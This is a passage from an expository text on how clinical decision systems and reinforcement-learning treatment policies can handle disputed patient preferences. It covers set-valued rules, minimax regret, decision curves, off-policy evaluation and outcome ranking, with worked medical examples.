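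Every survivor therefore scores higher than everyone who dies. This ranking is wrong for the woman who would rather die than live with severe brain damage, as the AI Clinician's would be. A long decline scores higher than a sudden death, though some people would prefer to die quickly. The instructions also steer the model towards a 3 for patients who move to hospice care, whether or not they wanted that care. Because the training uses the difference between scores, the step from an expected death to survival with brain damage counts as much as the step from continuing illness to a good recovery.

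The summaries record what doctors noticed and thought worth writing down, so a patient's wishes appear only if the doctor mentioned them. Even then, the scale includes no instruction for the language model to judge the outcome by those wishes. The three clinicians' agreement shows that the model applied the scale much as doctors would, but not that patients would accept the scale. A developer could ask patients to rank the five outcomes and train a different reward for those who prefer death to severe disability.

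### The case for explicit weights

One defence of hand-written rewards is that their weights are at least open to criticism. Fürnkranz and colleagues could object to the −60 because Zhao and colleagues had published it. A doctor who always gives the highest dose also weights outcomes implicitly, but nobody can look up those weights. The spending software supports this defence, because its target was explicit enough to replace. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as costs, which reduced their measure of racial bias by 84%.

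Learned rewards are harder to criticise in this way. Anyone can read the scale that Tan and colleagues gave the language model, but the final reward is a neural network with no single number for death or disability. A critic would have to test it on many invented patients to infer how much weight it gives each outcome, much as researchers do with people in choice experiments.

Publishing the weights also helps only if the people affected can understand them. A family will not learn much from "−60 and +15". It would be much more useful to express the weights as a trade-off, such as one additional death for every four additional cures. A doctor could then ask whether the patient would accept that trade-off before relying on the recommended dose.

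## What should a system recommend when the weights are only partly known?

A doctor rarely knows a patient's exact weights but often knows something about them. Suppose a surgeon talks with a woman who has cancer of the larynx and thinks her utility for life without normal speech is between 0.5 and 0.7. By the earlier calculation, surgery is better if her utility is above about 0.58 and radiation is better if it is below that, so either treatment could be better for her.

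Much of the research on treatment policies would require the outcome to be a single number. Wang and Tom (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that the field has concentrated on finding the policy that would give the best average outcome if everyone followed it. Other methods can work with partial knowledge of what a patient wants, but in general, the less they assume about her, the fewer treatments they can rule out.

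### Removing the worst options

One treatment dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose the hospital also has an older form of radiation that saves 30% of patients instead of 35% and affects speech in the same way. The newer form dominates it, so software can drop the older one without knowing any weights. The software cannot drop surgery or the newer radiation, because surgery is better for survival and the newer radiation is better for speech.

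Whether one treatment dominates another depends on which goals are listed. If the older radiation takes ten hospital visits and the newer one takes 35, a patient who lives three hours away could reasonably want the older one. Software that leaves travel off the list would remove that option before she saw it.

A range of weights can narrow the list further. The system keeps each treatment that is best for at least one weight in the range. For a range of 0.5 to 0.7, it keeps both surgery and radiation. If the surgeon's range were 0.65 to 0.8, surgery would be best throughout, and the system could recommend it without a more precise number.

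This step can also remove treatments that many patients would choose. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, give an example with four treatments and two goals, such as relief of symptoms and freedom from side effects:

| Treatment | Score on goal 1 | Score on goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| D | 4.6 | 4.6 |

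C dominates D. But C is not best for any weights, because A and B both average 5 when the goals count equally, and one of them scores more than 5 under any other weights. A patient who wants a tolerable result on both goals would still choose C. No weighted sum captures her preference, so Lizotte and Laber prefer to keep every treatment that no other treatment dominates. They would even like to keep D, which is only slightly worse than C and might suit a patient allergic to C.

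### Set-valued treatment rules

A set-valued rule assigns each patient a set of acceptable treatments instead of a single one. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, developed such a rule for two treatments and two outcomes. Clinicians do not have to say how much of one outcome is worth how much of the other. They only say, for each outcome separately, how large a difference would justify changing treatment if everything else stayed the same. The method then has three steps:

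1. Use trial data to estimate how much better one treatment would be than the other on each outcome, for a patient with given characteristics.
2. Recommend a single treatment if it is meaningfully better on at least one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other.
3. Otherwise, return both treatments and leave the choice to the clinician.

Laber and colleagues applied the rule to CATIE, a large American trial of schizophrenia drugs. The outcomes were symptoms and body mass index, both measured in percentiles, and a difference of five points counted as meaningful. Among 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, the rule compared olanzapine with three other drugs. For a typical patient, the estimates imply that olanzapine was about 6.5 points better on symptoms and 8 points worse on body mass index. The rule therefore returned both options, and it did so for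 every patient in the group.

The result was different for 56 patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms. For a typical patient, clozapine was about 19 points better than the alternatives on symptoms and only about 2 points worse on weight. The rule recommended clozapine alone to most of them, but returned both options for roughly the thinnest quarter, whose predicted weight gain was larger.

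The thresholds partly act as weights, even though clinicians set them one outcome at a time. If a meaningful change in symptoms required seven points instead of five, olanzapine's benefit for symptoms would fall below the threshold, while its effect on body weight would stay above the threshold for that outcome. The rule would then drop olanzapine from the typical patient's list.

A set-valued rule can also miss a goal. Laber and colleagues tried theirs on a depression trial that compared a drug alone with the same drug plus talking therapy, using depression and physical functioning as the outcomes. The combination was acceptable for almost everybody, and often the only acceptable option. The researchers point out that the therapy can require two clinic visits a week and a good deal of money, which neither outcome measures. A patient who cannot leave work twice a week might be better off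 with the drug alone.

Laber and colleagues also used simulated patients to compare the set-valued rule with a conventional policy that combines both outcomes in one score. When the treatments often had opposite effects on the two outcomes, slightly wrong weights could make the conventional policy nearly as bad as always picking the worst treatment on the rule's list. The set-valued rule did better, assuming clinicians would pick the best listed treatment 75% of the time. When most patients had one clearly best treatment, the conventional policy did well unless its weights were badly wrong.

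### When decisions come in sequence

A patient with schizophrenia might start a drug, gain 15 kilograms and then care more about her weight. Lizotte and Laber designed their method for sequences like this. It uses a multi-objective decision process, in which the reward at each step is a list of numbers, one for each goal, and the program never has to add them up.

The program starts with the last decision and works backwards. It estimates what each drug would do for each goal at that point and removes the dominated ones. The value of an earlier drug depends on which drug the patient will take later, which is not yet known. The program therefore checks many possible policies for the later choice, and keeps an earlier drug if it is undominated under at least one of them. For one group of patients there were more than 10^124 such policies, so the researchers considered only the 1,213 that a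 simple formula could produce.

Lizotte and Laber tested the method on data from CATIE, in which patients could start with any of five drugs. An earlier method, which assumed a weighted sum with fixed weights, left an average of 2.26 drugs to choose from. The new method left an average of 4.14 and removed nothing for about a third of the patient states. Lizotte and Laber regard more choice as an advantage when both methods are otherwise acceptable, but a list of four gives little help to a doctor choosing among five drugs. A stricter version, which kept a drug only if it remained acceptable under every later policy considered, left an average of 2.56.

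The stricter version also ignored differences too small to matter, which can give inconsistent results. Suppose half a point is the smallest difference that matters. Treatment X scores 4.9 on both goals, Y scores 3 and 5.2, and Z scores 1.8 and 5.6. X eliminates Y, which is much worse on the first goal and only trivially better on the second. Y eliminates Z for the same reason. But X does not eliminate Z, because Z is 0.7 points better on the second goal. Adding Y to the options would therefore remove Z from the list, even though Y itself is not worth choosing. Lizotte and Laber avoid this by removing a treatment only if another is at least as good on every goal and meaningfully better on one. A treatment that gives up a lot on one goal for a trivial gain on another stays on the list with a warning.

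### Minimax regret and averages

A system that has to name one treatment needs a further assumption. The minimax regret rule picks the treatment whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much a patient loses by getting that treatment instead of the one that is best for her. The rule requires a range of weights, but no assumption about which weights in the range are more likely.

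In the cancer example, surgery scores 0.60 × u, where u is the utility of life without normal speech, and radiation scores 0.35:

| | If u is 0.5 | If u is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for surgery | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Score for radiation | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Regret from surgery | 0.05 | 0 |
| Regret from radiation | 0 | 0.07 |

The worst regret is 0.05 for surgery and 0.07 for radiation, so the rule picks surgery, even though radiation is better for a patient whose weight is below 0.58. A regret of 0.05 is equivalent to losing five healthy survivors out of every 100 patients.

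Only the ends of the range affect this result. If the surgeon lowers the bottom of the range from 0.50 to 0.46, the worst regret from surgery rises to 0.074 and the rule switches to radiation. Few people could confidently say whether a patient's utility might be as low as 0.46. Another cautious rule, which picks the treatment with the best worst-case score, would choose radiation even with the original range, because surgery could score as little as 0.30.

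Averaging over the likely weights uses the whole range, but someone has to estimate how likely each weight is. If every utility between 0.5 and 0.7 is equally likely, the average is 0.6 and surgery scores slightly higher than radiation, 0.36 to 0.35. If three-quarters of similar patients have a utility of 0.55 and the rest have 0.65, the average is 0.575 and radiation scores higher, 0.350 to 0.345.

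*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) treats all weights in a range as equally likely, because experts can often give a reasonable range but not probabilities. This is a sensible starting point when nothing else is available, but it is still an assumption about patients, and in the cancer example it is enough to determine the treatment.

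### Estimating the weight from a questionnaire

Answers to a questionnaire can give a better idea of where a patient lies in the range. Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, developed a method that uses trial records containing each patient's characteristics, treatment, results on two outcomes and answers to yes-or-no questions. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, set out the steps:

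1. Estimate how each treatment affects each outcome, given a patient's characteristics and answers.
2. Treat her preference as a hidden number and estimate it from her answers, much as examiners estimate ability from a test.
3. Convert that number into a weight, w, between 0 and 1.
4. Recommend the treatment with the highest value of w × first outcome + (1 − w) × second outcome.

The olanzapine figures show how this would work. For a patient whose weight on symptoms is 0.7, olanzapine's advantage is 0.7 × 6.5 − 0.3 × 8, or about +2.2, so she should take it. For a patient whose weight is 0.5, it is about −0.8, so she should take one of the other drugs.

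Butler and colleagues prove that, with enough patients and questions, the recommendations become as good as those of a rule that knows every patient's preference. The proof assumes that the model linking answers to preferences is right, which is hard to check. When they applied the method to CATIE, the answers came from nine questions about attitudes to medication. Such answers may indicate who minds side effects more than others do, but not how much worsening of symptoms a patient would accept to reduce side effects. That trade-off comes from the model's assumptions about how the hidden number varies between patients and how it converts into a weight.

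In CATIE, symptom control tended to favour the newer drugs and side effects tended to favour an older one, perphenazine. The method's recommendations fell somewhere in between, but almost any compromise between the two outcomes would have done the same, so these results do not settle the matter either.

Another method, in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, infers the weights from doctors' past decisions. In a simulation by Kosorok and colleagues, doctors chose the right treatment only 60% of the time. The inferred policy scored 1.75, compared with 0.39 for the doctors and 1.90 for the best possible policy. But the simulated doctors made their mistakes at random, so the test did not cover mistakes that most doctors share.

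If a patient can state her own weight, the system can use a simpler method. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* proposes calculating policies for several weights in advance, then using the one whose weight is closest to hers.

### When to ask

In the cancer example, the surgeon only needs to ask the woman whether she would accept a 42% risk of immediate death to get her voice back. If she would, radiation suits her better, and if not, surgery does. The recommendation is the same whether her utility is 0.62 or 0.68.

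The value of asking is the average score when treatment depends on the answer, minus the average score of the best treatment chosen without asking. If all utilities from 0.5 to 0.7 are equally likely, surgery without asking scores 0.36. About 42% of patients are below the threshold, and switching them to radiation gains each of them 0.025 on average. Asking the question therefore raises the average score by about 0.01, equivalent to one more healthy survivor for every 100 patients. A long interview that measured each patient's utility exactly would produce the same gain compared with not asking.

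Patients near the threshold are the most likely to answer unreliably, but mistakes there do little harm. A woman with a utility of 0.57 who ends up with surgery loses only 0.008. One with a utility of 0.5 would lose 0.05, but she is less likely to answer wrongly.

If the surgeon already knows that the patient's utility is between 0.65 and 0.8, her answer to the question won't change the recommendation, and being asked may upset her. It would be better to ask whether anything else matters to her, such as the permanent opening in her neck. Medical evidence can also make the question unnecessary. If radiation saves only 30% of patients, the threshold falls to 0.50 and surgery is at least as good across the whole original range.

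### A decision model for severe lung disease

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a progressive lung disease in which a flare-up can make a patient's breathing fail. Patients can choose in advance between "full code", which allows doctors to put a tube in the windpipe and connect it to a ventilator, and "do not intubate", which rules this out. *A theoretical decision model to help inform advance directive discussions* (Hajizadeh, Crothers and Braithwaite, 2010) works out which directive gives more quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for patients with different preferences.

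Their model follows hypothetical patients into hospital and through possible ventilation and complications, until they die, go home or move into a care facility. Most of the probabilities come from published studies. The patient's preferences enter the model as the amount of life she would give up to avoid a month of complications from the tube, and the amount she would give up to avoid living permanently in a care facility. The model recommends "do not intubate" if either amount is large enough:

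| Severity of COPD | Time she would give up to avoid a month of complications | Time she would give up to avoid permanent care |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | More than 1 year | No threshold reported |
| Moderate | More than 6 months | More than 1 year |
| Severe | More than 3 weeks to 1 month | More than 2 months |

(The paper gives both three weeks and one month for severe disease.) Weaker preferences can combine. With severe disease, a patient who would give up more than a week to avoid each of the two outcomes should also choose "do not intubate".

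The thresholds fall as the disease gets worse because intubation helps less. For a patient who would give up no time to avoid the complications, "full code" adds 0.74 QALYs if the disease is mild and only 0.13 if it is severe. The most useful question therefore also depends on severity. A doctor might ask a patient with mild COPD whether she would give up a year to avoid the complications, and a patient with severe COPD whether she would give up a month.

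The recommendations for severe disease are also the least certain. Even for a patient who would not give up any time, the model switches to "do not intubate" if the probability of complications reaches about 62%, and Hajizadeh and colleagues found only one study that measured this probability. The model also compares only two directives, so it cannot recommend a time-limited trial of ventilation, which might suit a patient who could tolerate a week on a ventilator but not three months.

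### Hard constraints and large penalties

Developers can put hard constraints on risks as well as treating a patient's refusal as one. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that maximises treatment benefit while keeping risk at each stage below a preset cap. One of its examples is type 2 diabetes, in which more aggressive treatment tends to work better but also raises the risk of acute adverse events.

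A cap can give strange results for risks that patients are willing to trade for other benefits. If a developer caps the risk of dangerously low blood sugar at 5%, the system will accept a drug with a 4.9% risk and reject one with a 5.1% risk, even if the second prevents far more heart attacks. With a large penalty instead of a cap, the second drug could still win if its benefit were large enough, which is how many patients would think about the risk. A cap makes more sense for a limit that the patient regards as fixed.

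Constraints can also rule out every treatment. If the woman with cancer has refused surgery and the risks of radiation exceed a cap, the system has no cancer treatment to recommend. A program that uses only penalties would still pick surgery or radiation, and the doctor might not notice that the choice broke a limit. A system with constraints can report which limits conflict. The doctor may then decide that the cap was too strict for this patient, but only the patient can withdraw her refusal.

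### Does a list of options abandon the patient?

When several treatments remain, the system can list them and let the clinician choose. This helps most when the list excludes bad treatments. In one of Laber and colleagues' simulations, 80% of patients had a single best treatment. Someone who always picked the worst treatment on the list still did better than a clinician who considered every treatment and picked the best one 75% of the time. The advantage shrank as fewer patients had a single best treatment, because the list then excluded fewer treatments.

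There is some evidence that people use such lists well. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) presents a method that offers several nearly optimal actions instead of one. In a web navigation task, people who received hints based on this method did better than people or the computer working alone. But the method scores actions on a single goal, so the experiment did not test whether people can choose well when goals conflict.

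A clinician who receives only a list of options may also choose according to their own priorities or, like many of the providers in the 1997 laryngectomy study, misjudge what patients want. The list would be more useful with an explanation of what the choice depends on, for example that surgery offers better survival and radiation suits patients who would take a very large risk to keep their voice.

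Some patients, including more than a quarter of those in the Japanese myeloma survey, would rather leave the final decision to their doctor. Telling a frightened patient who asks what she should do that it depends on her values is accurate but doesn't help her much. This is a serious objection to software that talks directly to patients and gives them only a list.

The objection is weaker when a doctor receives the list, because the doctor can ask the patient one well-chosen question and then make a recommendation. If the patient would rather not answer, the doctor can still recommend surgery, explain that its worst-case regret is smaller, and say what would change the advice.

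Patients who want somebody else to decide are probably the most likely to follow such a default. If all utilities between 0.5 and 0.7 are equally likely, recommending surgery to all of these patients would give about 42% of them the treatment that suits them less. The software should therefore tell the doctor which rule produced the default, since the rule based only on the worst-case score would have recommended radiation.

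## Can recorded data show that a system is good when the weights are disputed?

Hospitals usually want evidence that a system gives good advice before they use it, and the cheapest source is the records of patients they have already treated. These records show what happened to each patient, but rarely how she would have weighed the possible outcomes. A developer can instead calculate how well the system performs under many different weights and check whether the conclusion changes.

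### Decision curves

Suppose software alerts doctors to patients who may have a serious infection. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have the infection. The software flags 200, of whom 80 have it (true positives) and 120 do not (false positives). Whether doctors should treat everyone it flags depends on how bad needless treatment is compared with a missed infection.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, derive this comparison from a single number, p, the risk of disease at which a patient would just accept treatment. At that risk she is indifferent, so p times the benefit of treating a real case must equal 1 − p times the harm of a needless treatment. One needless treatment is therefore p/(1 − p) times as bad as treating one real case is good, which gives:

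net benefit = true positives per patient − false positives per patient × p/(1 − p)

For a patient who would accept treatment once her risk of infection reached 10%, p/(1 − p) is 1/9 and the net benefit of the alert is 0.08 − 0.12/9, or about 0.067. This is as good as finding 67 infections per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. For a patient who would accept treatment only once her risk reached 50%, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12, or −0.04, so she would be better off if her doctor ignored the alert.

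| Risk at which the patient would accept treatment | Treat after an alert | Treat everybody | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.029 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.040 | −0.800 | 0 |

The alert is the best of the three strategies for thresholds between 2.5% and 40%. The upper limit is 40% because 80 of the 200 flagged patients have the infection, so the average risk among flagged patients is 40%. For anyone who wants treatment only above that risk, the alert alone is not enough reason to treat.

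A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, p. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) use the example of men deciding whether to have a biopsy after a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. A threshold of 10% means that missing a high-grade cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In their hypothetical study, a risk model does better than biopsying every man unless the threshold is below 2 or 3%, which they consider implausibly low for such an unpleasant procedure, so nobody needs to know each man's exact threshold. If the best strategy varied within the plausible range, they would typically call the model's benefit unproven, or limited to settings with particular preferences.

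Software that reports a risk can serve more patients than a fixed alert, because each patient can compare the risk with her own threshold. This works only if the risks are accurate. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, so a common measure of accuracy would not change either. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

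The threshold depends on medical facts as well as preferences. In another of their examples, a drug has a 1% risk of a side effect as harmful as the heart attack it might prevent. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth taking when the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%, even though the patient's values are the same.

### Averaging over patients

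A developer may want to summarise the whole curve in one number. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, plots net benefit for thresholds from 5% to 50% and adds it up over a range. For the infection alert, the average over that range is about +0.029, which looks like a success but hides the harm to patients with thresholds above 40%. The average also treats every threshold as equally common. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* (Talluri and Shete, 2016) proposes a weighted average for cases where the curves of two models cross, but any average can hide harm to a group of patients.

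Adding up net benefit across patients has a further problem. Net benefit is measured in units of one true positive, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that the method assumes a missed case is equally harmful at every threshold. But in practice, doctors often use low thresholds for the patients who have most to gain from treatment.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, show that averaging net benefit across groups can reverse a conclusion when the groups gain different amounts from treatment. Their example has two groups of equal size, with quality of life scored out of 100. Treating a real case adds 60 points in the first group and 45 in the second, while needless treatment removes 4 and 3 points respectively. The ratio of benefit to harm is 15 to 1 in both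 groups, so they share a treatment threshold of 6.25%. In the first group, a diagnostic model does worse than treating everybody because it misses 10% of cases, but it does better in the second. The model has the higher average net benefit, 0.4693 to 0.4667, but treating everybody gives a very slightly higher average quality of life, 91.50 to 91.49.

Wang and colleagues suggest calculating how much the benefit of treatment would have to differ between groups to change the overall result. They apply this to SCORE2, a European score for the risk of a first heart attack or stroke, as a guide to prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs. At a 3% threshold, which they chose for illustration, using the score is better than treating everybody among women, but slightly worse among men. The overall result favours the score, but it would reverse if treating a man who would otherwise have a heart attack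 or stroke did more than 2.16 times as much good as treating such a woman. Trial evidence puts the ratio at about 1.87, so the result still narrowly favours the score.

### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Decision curves suit a single decision where the records show who had the disease. They are less useful for a policy that recommends doses every few hours, because nobody knows what would have happened if a patient had received a different dose. Off-policy evaluation uses records of patients treated under one policy to try to estimate how another policy would have performed.

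Importance weighting is a common method for using recorded data to evaluate a new policy. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded condition. Doctors gave 20 of them a drug, and 14 of those survived. Of the other 80, 46 survived, so overall survival was 60%. The new policy would give everybody the drug. Each patient's weight is the chance that the new policy would choose the treatment she received, divided by the chance that the doctors would choose it. Patients who received the drug get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the rest get 0/0.8 = 0. The estimated survival under the new policy is (14 × 5 + 46 × 0)/100, or 70%.

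The method uses 20 patients to represent 100. It gives the right answer on average if the 20 are like the others, but it relies on little data, and this problem gets worse with each further decision because the weights multiply. If a policy makes three recommendations in a row, and doctors followed each one only 20% of the time, about one patient in 125 will have received all three, and that patient will have a weight of 125.

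In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, used recorded data to evaluate a sepsis policy much like the AI Clinician. Their test data covered 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatment the policy recommended throughout. These patients were also unusual, staying about 15 hours compared with 52 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

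Language models have not removed the difficulty. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that a policy fitted to clinicians' own actions had an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500. The weighted records therefore held about as much information as two or three unweighted ones.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do, or that allow more than one action. A system that offers a list of acceptable treatments therefore has a practical advantage, because more of the old records will match it. But the result then depends on how clinicians choose from the list.

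### Unrecorded reasons for treatment

More records would not necessarily correct the 70% estimate. Suppose half of the 100 patients were sturdy and half frail, a difference doctors could see at the bedside but did not record. Sturdy patients had an 80% chance of survival and frail ones 40%, with or without the drug. If doctors gave it to 15 sturdy patients and five frail ones, 12 + 2 = 14 of them would survive, as in the example. The true survival rate under the new policy would be 60%, the same as under the doctors.

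If the doctors had recorded frailty, the method would have worked. Each treated sturdy patient would have had a weight of 50/15 and each treated frail patient a weight of 50/5, and the estimate would have been (12 × 3.33 + 2 × 10)/100, or 60%. But no statistical test can show that the records contain every reason for treatment.

Jeter and colleagues found that giving no drugs scored better than what doctors did, and Komorowski and colleagues blamed this kind of bias. Gottesman and colleagues got a similar result with one version of the method.

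Tan and colleagues instead checked whether patients did worse the further their doctors departed from the policy, but Gottesman and colleagues found that this kind of check can make almost any policy look good. In their data, mortality was lowest when doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones, but they saw the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so when the recommended dose is low, the patients whose actual doses are furthest from it are mostly the sickest.

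*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more honest way to handle unrecorded reasons. The analyst uses medical judgment to set a limit on how strongly these reasons could have influenced treatment and outcome, then reports the range of values the policy could have within that limit. If the range for the drug ran from 58% to 75%, the records could not show that the policy was better than the doctors' 60%.

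### The same records with a different reward

The estimate also depends on which outcomes are included in the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested this on 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The policies were rules for choosing between combinations of drugs to prevent further clots. Importance weighting was too unreliable because its effective sample was about 0.2% of the patients, so Rhee mainly used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward a patient would collect under a given policy.

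One reward combined disability after three months with a penalty for getting worse in the first few days. On this measure, the learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0002). Rhee then used a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition on admission, and subtracted that prediction so that the reward reflected whether patients did better or worse than expected. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.291).

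Rhee concludes that the first reward counted differences in how ill patients were as effects of treatment. The subtraction may also have removed some real benefit, up to about 27% by Rhee's estimate. But even the larger advantage was only about 6% of the smallest difference in disability that matters clinically, so neither result is a good reason to change treatment.

Rhee's rewards differed in how well they isolated the effect of treatment. Rewards can also differ because people disagree about what is good for a patient, and better statistics cannot settle that disagreement. A developer can at least keep it visible by estimating how often each outcome would occur and adding the disputed value weights afterwards. The importance weights in the drug example do not depend on the reward, so the developer can use them to estimate rates of disability as well as survival.

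Suppose such estimates show that 30% of patients die under the doctors' policy, 10% survive with severe disability and 60% recover. Under a new policy, 24% die, 20% survive with severe disability and 56% recover. If the utility of severe disability is u, the doctors' policy scores 0.60 + 0.10 × u and the new one scores 0.56 + 0.20 × u:

| Utility of severe disability | Doctors' policy | New policy |
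|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

A study that counted only survival would report just the last row, an improvement from 70% to 76%. The full table shows that the new policy is better only for patients who put the utility of severe disability above 0.4. That threshold is also uncertain. With the same rise in disability, it would be 0.2 if the new policy reduced recoveries by two percentage points instead of four, and 0.6 if it reduced them by six. An effective sample of 25 patients is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

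The table evaluates one finished policy. Training with a different weight might have produced a different policy, so a developer should also retrain the program with several weights and check how much its recommendations change.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, puts these checks in order. The ladder has six rungs, and higher ones depend on the lower ones without replacing them:

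1. Formulation asks whether the states, actions and reward describe the clinical problem faithfully, and who chose the objective.
2. Identification asks whether the records can support the comparison at all, given rare actions and unrecorded reasons for treatment.
3. Estimation asks whether the policy improves expected outcomes, using several methods and simple baselines.
4. Stress testing asks whether the result survives plausible changes in the reward, the patients or the assumptions.
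5. Prospective study asks whether the system helps when clinicians use it.
6. Lifecycle evidence asks whether the benefit lasts as patients, staff and standards of care change.

Recorded data can contribute to the first four rungs, but the fifth requires studies with clinicians and patients. Zhao says that most research stops at retrospective results, which becomes a problem when people describe a high estimated score as a clinical improvement.

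Zhao argues that testing how sensitive the results are to the reward should be "a primary analysis", not a minor side experiment. If small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". When a trade-off is disputed, Zhao prefers reporting the undominated policies to reporting one weighted total.

This seems right, although sensitivity to the weights does not always mean that a developer has made a mistake. In the table above, the ranking changes at 0.4 because patients disagree about life with severe disability. The appropriate response is to use different policies for different patients. A developer who searches for one reward that gives stable results could settle on weights that suit only some of them. The ladder is also an untested proposal from a narrative review, and it does not specify how much a study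 should vary the weights. The range should at least cover the weights that real patients report.

### Ranking whole outcomes

Some statisticians try to avoid numerical weights by ranking outcomes in order of importance. Stuart Pocock and colleagues introduced the win ratio in 2012 for clinical trials with several outcomes. Analysts compare each patient who received one treatment with each patient who received the other. They look first at the most important outcome, usually death, and move to the next only if the pair is tied. The win ratio is the number of pairs that one treatment wins divided by the number it loses.

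Marc Buyse's generalised pairwise comparisons, published in 2010, work similarly for any list of outcomes. Analysts can require a minimum difference before declaring a winner. They usually report the share of pairs won minus the share lost.

In a hypothetical pair of patients with cancer of the larynx, Anna has surgery and lives for four years without normal speech, while Beth has radiation and lives for three years with normal speech. Anna wins the comparison if survival comes first, and Beth wins if speech does. Beth also wins if survival comes first but the analyst treats differences of less than 18 months as ties, because the comparison then moves on to speech.

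The method still contains weights even when everybody agrees on the order of the outcomes. Suppose three-year survival is 60% for surgery and 35% for radiation, as before, and only radiation preserves speech. In 39% of pairs, the surgery patient is alive and the radiation patient is dead, so surgery wins. In 14%, only the radiation patient is alive, so radiation wins. In another 21%, both are alive and radiation wins on speech. In the remaining 26%, both are dead and the pair is tied. Surgery therefore wins by 39 to 35, a ratio of 1.11. But 21 of radiation's 35 wins are over a patient who survived without normal speech, and few people who put survival first would count each of those as much as a win over a patient who died.

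Scott Evans and colleagues proposed desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR) in 2015 for trials of antibiotics. DOOR ranks each patient's overall outcome on one scale, for example from recovery without complications down to death. It then estimates the chance that a random patient on one treatment does better than a random patient on the other, counting ties as half. A chance of 50% means neither treatment is better.

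In the earlier sepsis example, intensive treatment saves more lives but leaves more survivors with severe brain damage, so the better treatment depends on which outcome is considered worse. If death is worse, a patient on intensive treatment has a 57.6% chance of doing better than one on limited treatment. If severe brain damage is worse, the chance falls to 44.4%, so limited treatment is preferable. An analyst could publish both results, or ask patients for their own rankings before treatment.

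Ranking also does not correct for bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment. Randomisation makes the groups in a trial alike on average, but in hospital records one group may have the better outcome in most pairs because its patients were healthier before treatment.

### Benchmark accuracy and clinicians' choices

Developers often test language models by measuring how often their answers match the decisions in patients' records. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) found in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* that this measure can miss differences that matter to doctors. They used more than 8,000 records from one Chinese hospital to train a small medical language model to diagnose infertility and plan treatment. One version learned to imitate written reasoning and the recorded decisions. Another was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded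 final answers that matched the records.

The version with the extra training had the highest average accuracy, 77.14% compared with 76.69%. Physicians reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each answer came from. They chose the imitating version as best 51.2% of the time and the more accurate one 26.2% of the time. They rated the imitating version's reasoning as clearer and its treatment plans as more feasible, although it included invented or irrelevant information more often (18.6% compared with 15.0%).

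The accuracy gap is less than half a percentage point, so the benchmark showed a near tie. It did not reflect the physicians' preference of about two to one. The small sample and the age and size of the model make it unsafe to assume that today's much stronger models would show the same pattern.

Physicians chose the third option in the comparison, the plan in the patient's own record, only 22.7% of the time, even though the benchmark had treated it as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues note that several ways of stimulating the ovaries can suit the same patient and that the choice may depend on the physician, so a model can lose marks for recommending a reasonable alternative.

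The physicians' ratings are not conclusive either. The physicians judged whether a plan was medically sound and practical, but no patients took part. A couple might prefer a slightly less effective plan with fewer injections or a lower bill, and neither the benchmark nor the ratings would show this.

Some newer evaluations separate the qualities that a single accuracy score combines. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians compared four AI systems' answers to 620 real clinical questions and rated clinical utility separately from accuracy, completeness and source quality.

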